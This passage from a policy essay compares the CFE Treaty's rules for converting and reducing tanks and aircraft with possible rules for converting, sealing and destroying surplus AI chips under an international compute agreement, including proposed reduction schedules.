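| Soviet Union | 7,575 | 749 | 10% | 9,890 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Germany | 2,834 | 237 | 8% | 5,474 | 516 | 9% |
| Romania | 1,476 | 150 | 10% | 1,003 | 315 | 31% |
| Poland | 1,120 | 150 | 13% | 227 | 322 | all |

The Soviet Union could combine conversion with the quotas for display, targets and accidents, which together would have covered about 19 percent of its surplus tanks and 40 percent of its surplus armoured combat vehicles. It would have had to destroy the rest.

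### Credit before the work was finished

A converted tank stopped counting towards the ceiling once workers had made the required cuts and the state had notified the other parties, even if it was not yet a bulldozer. The Soviet Union had argued for this rule because it wanted to be sure of meeting its liability within the 40 months.

Inspectors could watch the cuts but not the rebuilding, and a state did not have to accept more than ten visits a year to finished vehicles. Inspectors could presumably look at several vehicles in one visit, but at one per visit they would have needed 75 years to see 750 converted tanks.

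Two rules addressed the risk that a state would cut up a tank, claim credit for the reduction and never finish converting it. The state had to keep listing the vehicle in its regular exchange of military data until the conversion was complete. If it gave up on the conversion, it had to destroy the vehicle by one of the ordinary methods before the conversion deadline. Each state also had to announce at the start how many vehicles it planned to convert, and to state in its notice of each batch what the vehicles would become.

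### Why so few?

In 1996 Renner described conversion as "a very limited option, used mainly by Russia". Nobody seems to have published the total number of weapons converted. Wallner does not separate conversions from other reductions in the total of 47,424, and *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* does not give separate figures for destruction and conversion among the 14,500 weapons that Moscow promised to "destroy or convert" there.

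Inside the area of application, the caps limited the Soviet Union's successors to converting 3,749 vehicles, about 8 percent of Wallner's total. Renner's description suggests that the real number was much lower.

Cost is the most likely reason. *Coping with Surplus Weapons* (Bowers, Laurance and colleagues, 1995) called conversion the most constructive way to deal with surplus weapons, but said its scope was limited because equipment built for demanding military tasks is too inefficient and costly for civilians. A bulldozer based on a tank burns a lot of fuel and needs spare parts that no construction firm stocks. Renner adds that surplus equipment could flood commercial markets and harm civilian companies.

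Bowers and colleagues discuss missiles as a case where the economics differed. A rocket built to carry a warhead can also launch a satellite, so governments were reluctant to scrap their surplus. According to Renner, the US Air Force was selling a small portion of its retired Minuteman II missiles for satellite launches, which brought in revenue and avoided the expense of destroying missiles that had cost more than $10 million each.

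AI chips are more like these rockets than like tanks, because they are valuable to civilians and need no modification for civilian use. Few states came close to the CFE caps on conversion, but chip owners would probably convert as many chips as the rules allowed.

### Aircraft that could still fly

The treaty had a separate procedure for trainer aircraft that could carry weapons. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions*, a state could disarm these aircraft and keep flying them. They then no longer counted as combat aircraft. This is closer to converting a chip, since the aircraft kept their main ability.

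The protocol covered seven Soviet models, from the MiG-15U to the MiG-25U, and the list was final. A state could reclassify up to 550 aircraft, of which no more than 130 could be MiG-25Us. Mechanics had to remove:

- the fittings and launchers for weapons
- the panels that selected, armed and fired them
- any aiming equipment that the pilot did not need for navigation or flight control
- electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems, with their antennas

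They also had to remove the wiring for these systems or, where that was impractical, cut sections out of it. An air force that had kept the removed parts therefore could not simply plug them back in.

At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of each model, the state had to send the other parties a diagram of its weapon systems, a list of the parts it would remove, and photographs of each part's position before and after removal. Other states could inspect the certification. If none of them raised a question within 30 days of hearing that the certification was complete, the aircraft stopped counting toward the treaty's limits, though the parties could still inspect it later.

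This option was generous to the Soviet Union, which had to cut 1,461 combat aircraft. The option could cover 550 of them, or 38 percent. If the Soviet Union had also used the quotas for display, ground instruction, target drones and accidents, it could have met 78 percent of its liability without cutting up or crushing any aircraft.

An even gentler rule applied to the MT-LB, a lightly armoured vehicle that the Soviet army used mostly to tow anti-tank guns. According to *Article XXII*, part of the American commentary, the Soviet Union wanted to leave the MT-LB out of the treaty. NATO agreed not to count those that could no longer carry troops. To convert one, workers removed the seats on the left side and welded ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. They did not have to do this at a reduction site.

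The Soviet Union reported that it had already modified all but 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs when it signed. If the other 8,900 had counted, its liability for armoured combat vehicles would have been about 18,800 instead of 9,890. A workshop could presumably have reversed the modification in about a day by cutting out the racks and putting the seats back. NATO accepted the exclusion partly because its own armies had similar vehicles that did not count, and the other parties could still inspect the modified ones.

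Koulik and Kokoski describe a similar compromise over two versions of the Mi-24 helicopter that the Soviet Union used for reconnaissance and related tasks. NATO objected that the Soviet Union could quickly convert them into attack helicopters, but agreed to exempt up to 100 because there were so few.

### Slower links between chips

The closest equivalent to disarming a trainer aircraft might be limiting a chip's interconnect. Each chip would calculate as fast as before, but large groups of chips would work together much more slowly.

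In one common training method, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and repeatedly exchange corrections to its parameters. A full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model is about two terabytes. A Rubin GPU could send that to other chips in its rack in a second or two, and over the network to chips outside the rack in at most about ten seconds. At 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which Scher and colleagues would treat chips as one cluster, the same transfer would take almost 11 minutes. A training run may need many thousands of these exchanges.

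The United States has tried a mild version of this limit. Its October 2022 export controls restricted chips that had both high calculating speed and fast links, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. The H800 calculated as fast as an H100 in the formats used for AI, but its links to neighbouring chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

These links were still fast enough for advanced training. In 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software designed to use the slower links efficiently. The model roughly matched leading American models from a few months earlier. By then the United States had changed its rules to restrict chips based on their computing speed alone.

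An agreement could impose a far lower limit, but engineers can also reduce how much data chips exchange. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers trained small language models on separate groups of chips that communicated about 500 times less than usual, with little or no loss of quality. If this worked equally well for the largest models, an 11-minute delay per exchange would matter much less.

A very strict limit would also hurt civilian users, because many models are too large for one chip. Allowing groups of four Rubin GPUs to keep fast links among themselves would be a reasonable compromise. Each group would have 1,152 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with 576 billion parameters at two bytes each. A group at a separate site would also be within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and colleagues' draft, but if 18 groups shared a building, the draft would still count all 72 GPUs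 as one cluster.

An owner could undo a conversion that only changed a setting, but would need new switches if workers had removed and shredded the ones that connect the chips in a rack. Inspectors would therefore have to track switches as well as chips. They could check a conversion by confirming that the switches are gone and timing a data transfer between chips. They would need to return occasionally, since an owner could install new switches after they left.

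### Chips that only run finished models

Most civilian users need to run AI models but not train them, so converted chips would keep most of their civilian value if a rule barred them only from training.

In their 2024 report on verifying AI agreements, Scher and Thiergart are doubtful about such inference-only chips (inference means running a model). One reason for doubt is that training and inference use largely the same calculations. For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six calculations per parameter and inference takes about two. Training's other four are mostly multiplications of the same kind, used to work out how to adjust the parameters. An existing AI chip has no separate training circuit that workers could remove.

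Some training methods use only the calculations needed to run the model. They try small random changes to its parameters and keep those that improve the results. These methods are usually much less efficient than standard training, but a state with a million idle chips might use them anyway.

Nvidia's H20, another chip designed to comply with American export rules, is well suited to running models, which often depends more on memory speed than on calculating speed. In 16-bit arithmetic it has about 15 percent of the H100's calculating speed, but it has more memory and equally fast links to other chips. It can still train models, although it takes nearly seven H20s to match the calculating speed of one H100.

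Converting an H100 into something like an H20 would mean permanently disabling most of its calculating circuits. Manufacturers routinely switch off faulty sections of a chip before they sell it, so this may be possible at the factory. It is much less clear whether anyone could do it reliably to millions of chips already in use. An inspector could time a large calculation to check that the chip was slow, but that would not prove that the slowdown was permanent.

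A company could also design a new chip with one model's parameters permanently fixed in its circuits. That chip could not train another model, but it would replace surplus chips rather than convert them.

### Locks in the firmware

New firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could limit the chip's speed, block unapproved programs, or require a new licence every few weeks. Installing it would be by far the cheapest form of conversion, because owners could leave the chips in their racks.

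Nvidia tried something similar in February 2021, when it wanted more of its graphics cards to go to gamers. It added a limiter that detected the calculations for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia said a security check between the driver software, the chip and the firmware would stop users from removing the limiter. The next month, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on one model. By May 2022, publicly available mining software ran at full speed on most of the limited cards.

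Nvidia's mining limiter was a commercial product meant to discourage ordinary buyers, and a lock designed for a treaty could be much stronger. But a government would also be better equipped to defeat it, since it could employ specialists and take chips apart in a laboratory. A lock on training would also have to distinguish training from other, very similar work, much as Nvidia's limiter had to recognise mining.

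Inspectors could have each chip report its firmware version, signed with the private key the manufacturer built into it. But the manufacturer can also approve new firmware, so if an American company controlled the locks, China might fear that the company would secretly unlock American chips or shut down Chinese ones. Requiring both governments to approve any new firmware would ease that fear, but existing chips were not designed to require two approvals.

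Until chips have security features that could resist a competent state, a lock would not reliably prevent tampering, but it might reveal it if inspectors visited often enough.

### Civilian data centres under inspection

An agreement could leave the chips as they are and require their owners to move them to declared data centres that serve civilian customers. This is chip consolidation with an added rule about who may use the chips.

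The CFE Treaty would not have treated this as a reduction. A tank in a fenced storage site still counted towards the ceiling, even though inspectors could visit it. The treaty did restrict who could use a converted vehicle, but only after workers had destroyed its gun and armour.

Restricting who can use an unchanged chip requires constant supervision. Operators could use a data centre to design medicines in the morning and train a military AI in the afternoon, and the building would look the same. Inspectors would need reliable records of what the chips were doing, and in 2025 researchers were still learning how to produce them.

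Where converted chips are kept could matter more than whether they are labelled "civilian". A state can expel inspectors from its own territory and use the chips that day, but if the chips were in a neutral country, it would have to persuade that country to cooperate or take them by force. Owners of chips kept abroad could still sell computing power to customers at home over the network. Governments might accept this for some of their chips, but probably not for those that ran their hospitals or banks, because the host country could cut off access.

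| Conversion | What the owner loses | Can the owner restore it? | How would an inspector know? | Closest CFE rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links limited by removing switches | Fast training across many chips | Yes, with new switches | Look for the switches and time a transfer | Disarmed trainer aircraft |
| Most calculating circuits disabled | Most of the chip's speed | Uncertain | Time a calculation, which cannot prove permanence | Cuts to gun and armour |
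| Firmware lock | Whatever the lock forbids | Yes, by defeating or replacing the firmware | Check the signed firmware version | Modified MT-LB |
| Monitored centre at home | Secrecy about use | Yes, by expelling inspectors | Constant monitoring | Storage, which still counted |
| Monitored centre abroad | Physical control | Only with the host's help or by force | Constant monitoring, plus checks on moves | None |

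### A bulldozer cannot fight

The main objection to converting chips is that a chip in civilian use performs the same calculations as before, so one that answers customers' questions could help to train a dangerous model an hour later. Conversion under the CFE Treaty changed what a tank could do, because a tank without a gun, a turret or the top of its hull is no use in an armoured attack, whoever drives it.

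The trainer aircraft and the MT-LB weaken this objection somewhat. Both kept most of their abilities, but the parties accepted them because each had lost an important one. A single AI chip is not dangerous. Advanced training needs thousands of chips with fast links, so removing the links or scattering the chips over many sites would also take away an important ability. To reverse the conversion, a state would have to obtain switches, move racks and find a building with enough power. That might take weeks or months, during which other states could respond.

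This reply works only for physical changes. It gives little support to firmware locks or to moving chips to domestic civilian data centres, because a government could reverse either measure before anyone had time to act. It also holds only if training is the activity worth preventing.

### How much does running a model add?

That assumption was reasonable a few years ago, when a model's abilities depended mostly on its training and running it only put them to use. Three developments have since made running models more important.

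Since 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before answering. These models generally do better on difficult problems when they use more computing power for that reasoning, so a state with more chips can get better answers from the same model.

Running models has also become a large part of training them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of the computing power goes into producing the attempts, and inference-only chips could do that work. The owner could then send the results to a smaller number of unrestricted chips, which would adjust the model.

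Finally, models can now do much of the work of programmers and researchers, and more chips mean more copies working at once. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 200 billion calculations to produce one. An H100 working at a tenth of its top speed could produce about 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each. Two million converted H100s could therefore run about 20 million copies. If 1 percent of them worked on AI research, 200,000 copies would be doing research around the clock, though they would still need unrestricted chips for many of their experiments.

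If the main fear is an AI beyond human control, running an existing model is still less dangerous than training a much better one, because a state limited to today's models would know roughly what they could do. But a converted chip is worth far more to its owner's AI programme than a tank converted into a bulldozer is to an army, so an agreement that counted converted chips as eliminated would be too generous.

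### Converted chips free up other chips

Another weakness of conversion is that when a converted chip takes over civilian work, it frees an unrestricted chip for training. The CFE negotiators hardly had to consider this problem, because an army did not gain a tank by owning another bulldozer.

Suppose a state with five million chips uses three million to run models for customers and two million for training. It accepts a ceiling of three million and converts its two million surplus chips so that they can only run models. The converted chips take over two-thirds of the work of running models for customers, and one million unrestricted chips do the rest. Even if the conversion is perfect and permanent, the state still has two million chips for training, as many as before.

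A cap on conversions would largely solve this problem. So would counting each converted chip as a fraction of an ordinary one. If a converted chip counts as *w*, a state that destroys nothing has to convert:

*chips to convert = liability ÷ (1 − w)*

If *w* is one half, the state in the example has to convert four million chips to remove two million from the count. That leaves it with one million unrestricted chips.

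| Rule | Destroyed | Converted | Unrestricted | Available for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 2,000,000 | 0 | 3,000,000 | 0 |
| Conversion up to 5.7% of the ceiling | 1,829,000 | 171,000 | 3,000,000 | 171,000 |
| Conversion up to 15% of the ceiling | 1,550,000 | 450,000 | 3,000,000 | 450,000 |
| Unlimited, converted chips count as half | 0 | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Unlimited, converted chips count as zero | 0 | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

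The last column assumes that customers still need three million chips. A state could always train more by serving customers less, but it would have to give something up. In this example, counting a converted chip as less than one third would not change the number of chips available for training.

The CFE percentages would work fairly well for chips, although the negotiators chose them to suit Soviet tanks. Owners could convert a few hundred thousand chips for use in places such as hospitals and universities, but would have to destroy most of the surplus. They would lose much more than under unlimited conversion, which would make the agreement harder to negotiate.

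CFE states received credit for converting a tank as soon as they had cut it up, because it could no longer fight. A chip with its switches removed still works, so its owner should receive credit only once it is installed at its permitted site and inspectors have tested it. Owners who missed the deadline would have to shred the chip, just as CFE states had to destroy vehicles they did not finish converting.

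Converted tanks also stopped counting under the treaty once the conversion was complete. Converted chips should instead stay on the register, like the trainer aircraft that inspectors could still visit, until someone certifies their destruction.

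## How long should a reduction period for AI chips be?

The CFE Treaty's 40-month reduction period suited tanks because Europe's armies were shrinking anyway and tanks changed little in that time. At recent rates, the world's stock of AI chips would grow more than twentyfold in 40 months, and AI models would become much more capable. A better schedule for chips would stop the stock from growing on the first day, switch off the surplus within about four months and finish destroying it within about 18 months.

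### How much would the stock grow?

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips sold by January 2026 had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. In May Epoch AI estimated that the figure was about 20 million and that the stock had tripled during 2025. If the stock has since grown at 2.6 times a year, it reached about 35 million by December 2026 if the May estimate described that month, or about 50 million if it described the end of 2025. The totals come from sales, so they probably include some chips that have since failed.

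A stock that doubled every ten months, or grew about 2.3 times a year, would grow 16-fold in 40 months. Recent estimates of annual growth are all higher. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6 times over one year. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022.

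| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2.3× | 10 months | 16× |
| New chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 21× |
| Computing capacity, over one year | 2.6× | 9 months | 24× |
| Total capacity, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | 53× |

Juniewicz and You measured chip sales, not the total stock of chips. But if sales keep doubling every nine months, the stock will soon grow at about the same pace, because recent sales make up most of it.

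Growth in quarterly sales has slowed since 2023, when it was about sixfold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It may still be slowing, although the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests the market may just be between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

Suppose a state with computing power equal to five million H100s destroys two million over 40 months, but its stock otherwise grows 2.5-fold each year. It ends the period with about 104 million instead of 106 million. New chips would make up for the cut in less than five months.

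If a ceiling of three million applied only at the end of the reduction period, as the CFE ceilings did, this state would have to scrap about 103 million H100-equivalents. Owners would probably buy fewer chips as the deadline approached, but a chip that paid for itself in two years would still be worth buying at the start of the period.

An agreement would therefore have to stop the stock from growing on the day it took effect. Even a few months' delay would matter. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in one quarter of 2026. They put the chips' combined computing power at two million H100s, which equals the example state's whole reduction liability.

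Factories could stay open to make replacements for chips that owners had destroyed, as long as no state's total computing power rose. Scher and colleagues' more permissive draft would halt production only at factories that inspectors could not monitor, so the world's stock of chips could keep growing under supervision.

New generations of chips would also arrive during a long reduction period. Nvidia launched the H100's generation in late 2022, and sales of the next one, Blackwell, took off in early to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. Rubin chips began shipping in 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. At that pace, two more generations could arrive within 40 months, and owners could meet their targets by scrapping chips they were about to replace anyway.

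### How many chips would fail on their own?

If production stopped, some of the surplus would disappear without anyone destroying it. Chip owners publish little about failures, so the rate is uncertain.

The best-known figures on chip failures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Over 54 days, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times. That is equivalent to faults in about 9 percent of the chips a year. The rate of permanent failure was probably lower, because technicians can get some faulty chips working again and new hardware tends to fail more often in its first months.

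Owners often retire chips that still work, so a chip's useful life can be shorter than its physical life. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts. In 2025 Amazon cut this period from six years to five for some of its servers, citing the pace of AI development. If nobody could buy newer chips, owners would have good reason to run their old ones for longer.

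The critic of *AI 2040* thought that chips probably fail after about five years. Even if every chip did, wear would remove only about a fifth of the world's computing power in the first 40 months after production stopped, because half the computing power in a stock that has been growing 2.5-fold a year is less than nine months old. Wear would take more than four years to remove half the stock, and most of the rest would fail within the following year.

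The next table assumes a constant failure rate instead. It shows what would happen to a state that has five million similar chips and must remove two million.

| Chips that fail each year | Fail within 40 months | Number of chips | Share of the liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 330,000 | 16% |
| 5% | 16% | 790,000 | 39% |
| 9% | 27% | 1,350,000 | 67% |

At the highest failure rate, the state could meet two-thirds of its liability by waiting for chips to fail. It would also have up to 40 months' use of those chips before they failed.

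There is still a good case for counting failed chips once inspectors have certified their destruction. A ceiling is meant to limit working chips, and a state that received no credit for failures would end up well below it. In the example, the state would destroy two million working chips and then lose hundreds of thousands of the three million it was allowed to keep, because 9 percent fail each year. If the parties want fewer chips to remain, they should set a lower ceiling.

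Early deadlines would solve the problem of delay, because a state that had to remove a large share of its surplus within a few months could not wait for the chips to fail.

### Scrapping the oldest chips first

Owners who could choose which chips to destroy would start with the slowest. Consider a company with 600,000 old chips, each with a performance of 1, and 400,000 new ones with a performance of 5. Its total performance is:

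*600,000 × 1 + 400,000 × 5 = 2,600,000*

The company could halve its number of chips by scrapping 500,000 old ones, which would remove only 19 percent of its performance, or by scrapping all the new chips and 100,000 old ones, which would remove 81 percent.

CFE states similarly destroyed old tanks and kept newer ones. This mattered less for tanks, since a new tank is rarely worth five old ones, whereas one Rubin GPU can replace about four H100s. The gap between old and new chips may be larger for running models. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

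Interim targets based on performance would prevent this. Owners could be required to remove a share of their surplus performance by each date, but could choose which chips to remove. Alternatively, each target could apply separately to every generation, much as the CFE targets applied separately to tanks and artillery. The table applies these two rules and the chip-count rule to the same company, using the CFE schedule of 25, 60 and 100 percent. The company has to cut half its chips under the chip-count rule, half its performance under the performance rule, and half of each generation under the generation rule.

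| Share of liability due | Target counts chips | Target counts performance | Target for each generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 125,000 chips, 5% of performance | 325,000 chips, 12.5% | 125,000 chips, 12.5% |
| 60% | 300,000 chips, 12% | 636,000 chips, 30% | 300,000 chips, 30% |
| 100% | 500,000 chips, 19% | 740,000 chips, 50% | 500,000 chips, 50% |

A performance target would probably suit owners better. The company would keep 260,000 new chips, which need less power and space than a mixture with the same total performance. But those chips would be more useful for a large training run, and inspectors would have to witness 240,000 more chips being destroyed. If the main worry is training, separate targets for each generation are safer.

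The parties could also require owners to scrap their newest chips first. The company could then halve its total computing performance by destroying only 260,000 chips. This would be the quickest method, but the most expensive for the owner.

### Time for a last training run

During the reduction period, a state would still have its surplus chips and would know that it was about to lose them. It could use them for one more large training run and keep the trained model after the chips were gone.

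The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ calculations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If it averages 40 percent of that in practice, two million H100s would need about a week to repeat the run, and about ten weeks to do one ten times as large.

No single site is that big. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed an Anthropic and Amazon data centre in New Carlisle as the largest known, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. That site could repeat the run in three weeks.

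How much use a state gets from its surplus depends on the schedule as well as the final deadline. Under the CFE phases, an owner who waited until just before each deadline would have all the surplus chips for 16 months, 75 percent of them for the next 12, and 40 percent for the last 12:

*16 + 0.75 × 12 + 0.4 × 12 = 29.8 months of full use*

| Schedule | Months of full use of the surplus | Runs the size of Grok 4's on two million H100s |
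|---|---|---|
| CFE phases, each met at the last moment | 29.8 | about 120 |
| Steady destruction over 40 months | 20 | about 80 |
| Steady destruction over 12 months | 6 | about 25 |
| All surplus switched off on day 120 | 4 | about 16 |
| All surplus switched off on day 10 | 0.3 | 1 |

Owners probably wouldn't repeat the same run 120 times, but they could do a few much larger runs or use the chips for research.

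A ban on large training runs would help if inspectors could enforce it. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Two million H100s could pass that limit in about 21 minutes, so inspectors would have to detect the run almost as soon as it began. Checking that the chips had no power would be much easier.

The chips a state may keep could also train a model. Removing the surplus quickly therefore matters most if inspectors can monitor the kept chips, or if customers need most of them, as in the example where three million chips run models for the public.

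### How far would AI advance in the meantime?

METR, an American organisation that tests what AI models can do, tracks their "time horizon". This is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours.

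If that pace continued, the time horizon would double during a 120-day period, grow 32-fold in 18 months, and grow about 2,200-fold in 40 months. By month 16, the first CFE deadline, models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 15 weeks. These figures are not a forecast, but they show how little negotiators setting a 40-month deadline could know about the AI that would exist by then.

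The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's method, accounts for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but one kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low.

The trend comes from years in which developers had more chips every quarter, so stopping production would probably slow it. How much it would slow depends on how far AI can speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this question. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises its finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible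 range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a chip shortage would hold research back, but thinks a shortage could still do so later. Some improvements may also appear only when developers train larger models, which a cap on chips would make harder.

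Better software would erode the effect of any cut. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, within eight months, a state that halved its chips could train as good a model as before. This would happen however long the reduction period was, unless the agreement also restricted research. But a state that spread the cut over 40 months would be far more capable at the end than at the start, so the parties would never see a slowdown. A fast cut would set AI development back for a while, and could give governments time to agree on limits for research.

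### Reasons to take longer

A longer period would let companies, which have customers, staff and debts, close data centres in an orderly way. It would also give hospitals and banks that rent chips time to move their work elsewhere. An owner who spread a new chip's cost over five or six years would have written off more than half of it by month 40, so governments could pay less compensation. However, the owner would lose less because it had used the chip for most of its life, which the agreement was supposed to prevent.

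Governments would also need time to recruit and train inspectors. The CFE Treaty's inspectors began with a four-month baseline period, and they were checking types of weapon that armies had studied for decades. Nobody has yet inspected AI chips under a treaty. A rushed inspector might certify the destruction of fake chips, and nobody could detect the mistake once the fragments had gone to a smelter.

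A short period also leaves little time to correct mistakes. The CFE parties approved cheaper ways to destroy tanks in May 1993, ten months after reductions began. That was a quarter of the way through the 40-month reduction period, but would be more than halfway through an 18-month one. Governments could reduce this risk by jointly destroying a few thousand chips as a trial during negotiations.

Finally, more states would miss a tighter deadline. A few missed the CFE deadline even with 40 months, and Belarus missed it mainly because it lacked money. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, all among the richest in the world, held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies could afford to destroy chips quickly, but they and their governments would have much stronger reasons to delay.

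Shredding capacity would not limit the pace of reduction. To destroy its two million surplus chips over 14 months, the example state would have to process about 4,700 a day, which one shredder could do by running for most of the day.

### Seal first, destroy later

Most of these reasons for taking longer apply to destroying the chips, but most of the dangers come from chips still in use. The parties could therefore seal the surplus at once and destroy it over the following months.

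To seal a data centre, workers would disconnect the power to the surplus racks, and inspectors would count the chips, seal the doors and cabinets, and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start these inspections immediately, since they need no new technology. Electricity meters would provide another check. The Decoder reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts, so two million would use about 1.3 gigawatts if someone switched them all back on.

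Sealing chips where they are would also be quicker than consolidating them, because chips that nobody may use do not need a working data centre. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find large data centres within days or weeks, but warn that gathering chips from other sites could take longer because owners might have to build space for them.

As with any monitored storage, a government could expel the inspectors and have the chips running again within days. During the first four months, workers could shred the switches that link the chips in each rack, to make a restart less useful for training.

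Owners would object to losing the use of their chips before receiving any compensation, so governments would have to start paying when they sealed the chips rather than when they shredded them. Because sealed chips would earn nothing, a company would have little to gain from delaying their destruction. Its government might still want a delay in case the agreement collapsed.

Sealed chips should therefore keep counting toward the ceiling until someone destroys them, as stored tanks did. In the meantime, they could serve as spares. If 9 percent of the three million permitted chips failed each year, the state could replace the failed chips with sealed ones and have the failed ones shredded, which would reduce its total by 270,000 chips a year. Inspectors would have to attend whenever anyone opened a seal, so it would be best to make these exchanges in batches.

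It is harder to decide whether owners could get sealed chips back. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could monitor an AI chip and restrict its use. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Owners of sealed chips would ask governments to postpone the shredding until it was ready. That would be reasonable if the parties had adopted the ceiling only because they could not verify how chips were used. If they wanted the world to have less computing power, the new processor would give them no reason to wait. The parties should decide before signing whether sealed chips could be returned, since Russia's repeated extensions for its tanks beyond the Urals show how easily a deadline can move later.

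A schedule along these lines might look like this:

| Deadline | What each state must have done |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Stopped its total computing power from growing |
| Day 10 | Sealed surplus chips in data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 40 | Sealed surplus chips in data centres above 10,000 |
| Day 120 | Sealed all other surplus chips and shredded their switches |
| Month 8 | Destroyed half of its surplus performance |
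| Month 13 | Destroyed 80 percent |
| Month 18 | Destroyed all of it |

The first sealing dates follow the staged plan that Scher and colleagues suggest for declaring data centres. The destruction targets are only a proposal. The CFE's reductions started slowly, but under these targets a state would have to destroy half of its surplus performance in the first 44 percent of the period.

Owners should destroy the newest chips in the sealed surplus first. They would accept this order more easily for sealed chips than for chips in use, because they would eventually lose all the sealed chips anyway. Suppose the company with old and new chips had to halve its performance and chose to give up all 600,000 old chips and 140,000 new ones. If it destroyed the 140,000 new chips first, it would remove 54 percent of its surplus performance by shredding only 19 percent of the surplus chips.

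The CFE phases were useful mainly because they showed which states were falling behind while there was still time to help or pressure them. They did not protect a state that had destroyed its weapons on time from one that had not. For chips, two rival states could destroy their surplus in matched batches, with neither starting its next batch until inspectors had certified the other's previous one. If one side stopped, the other could stop too, and each would still have the rest of its surplus under seal.
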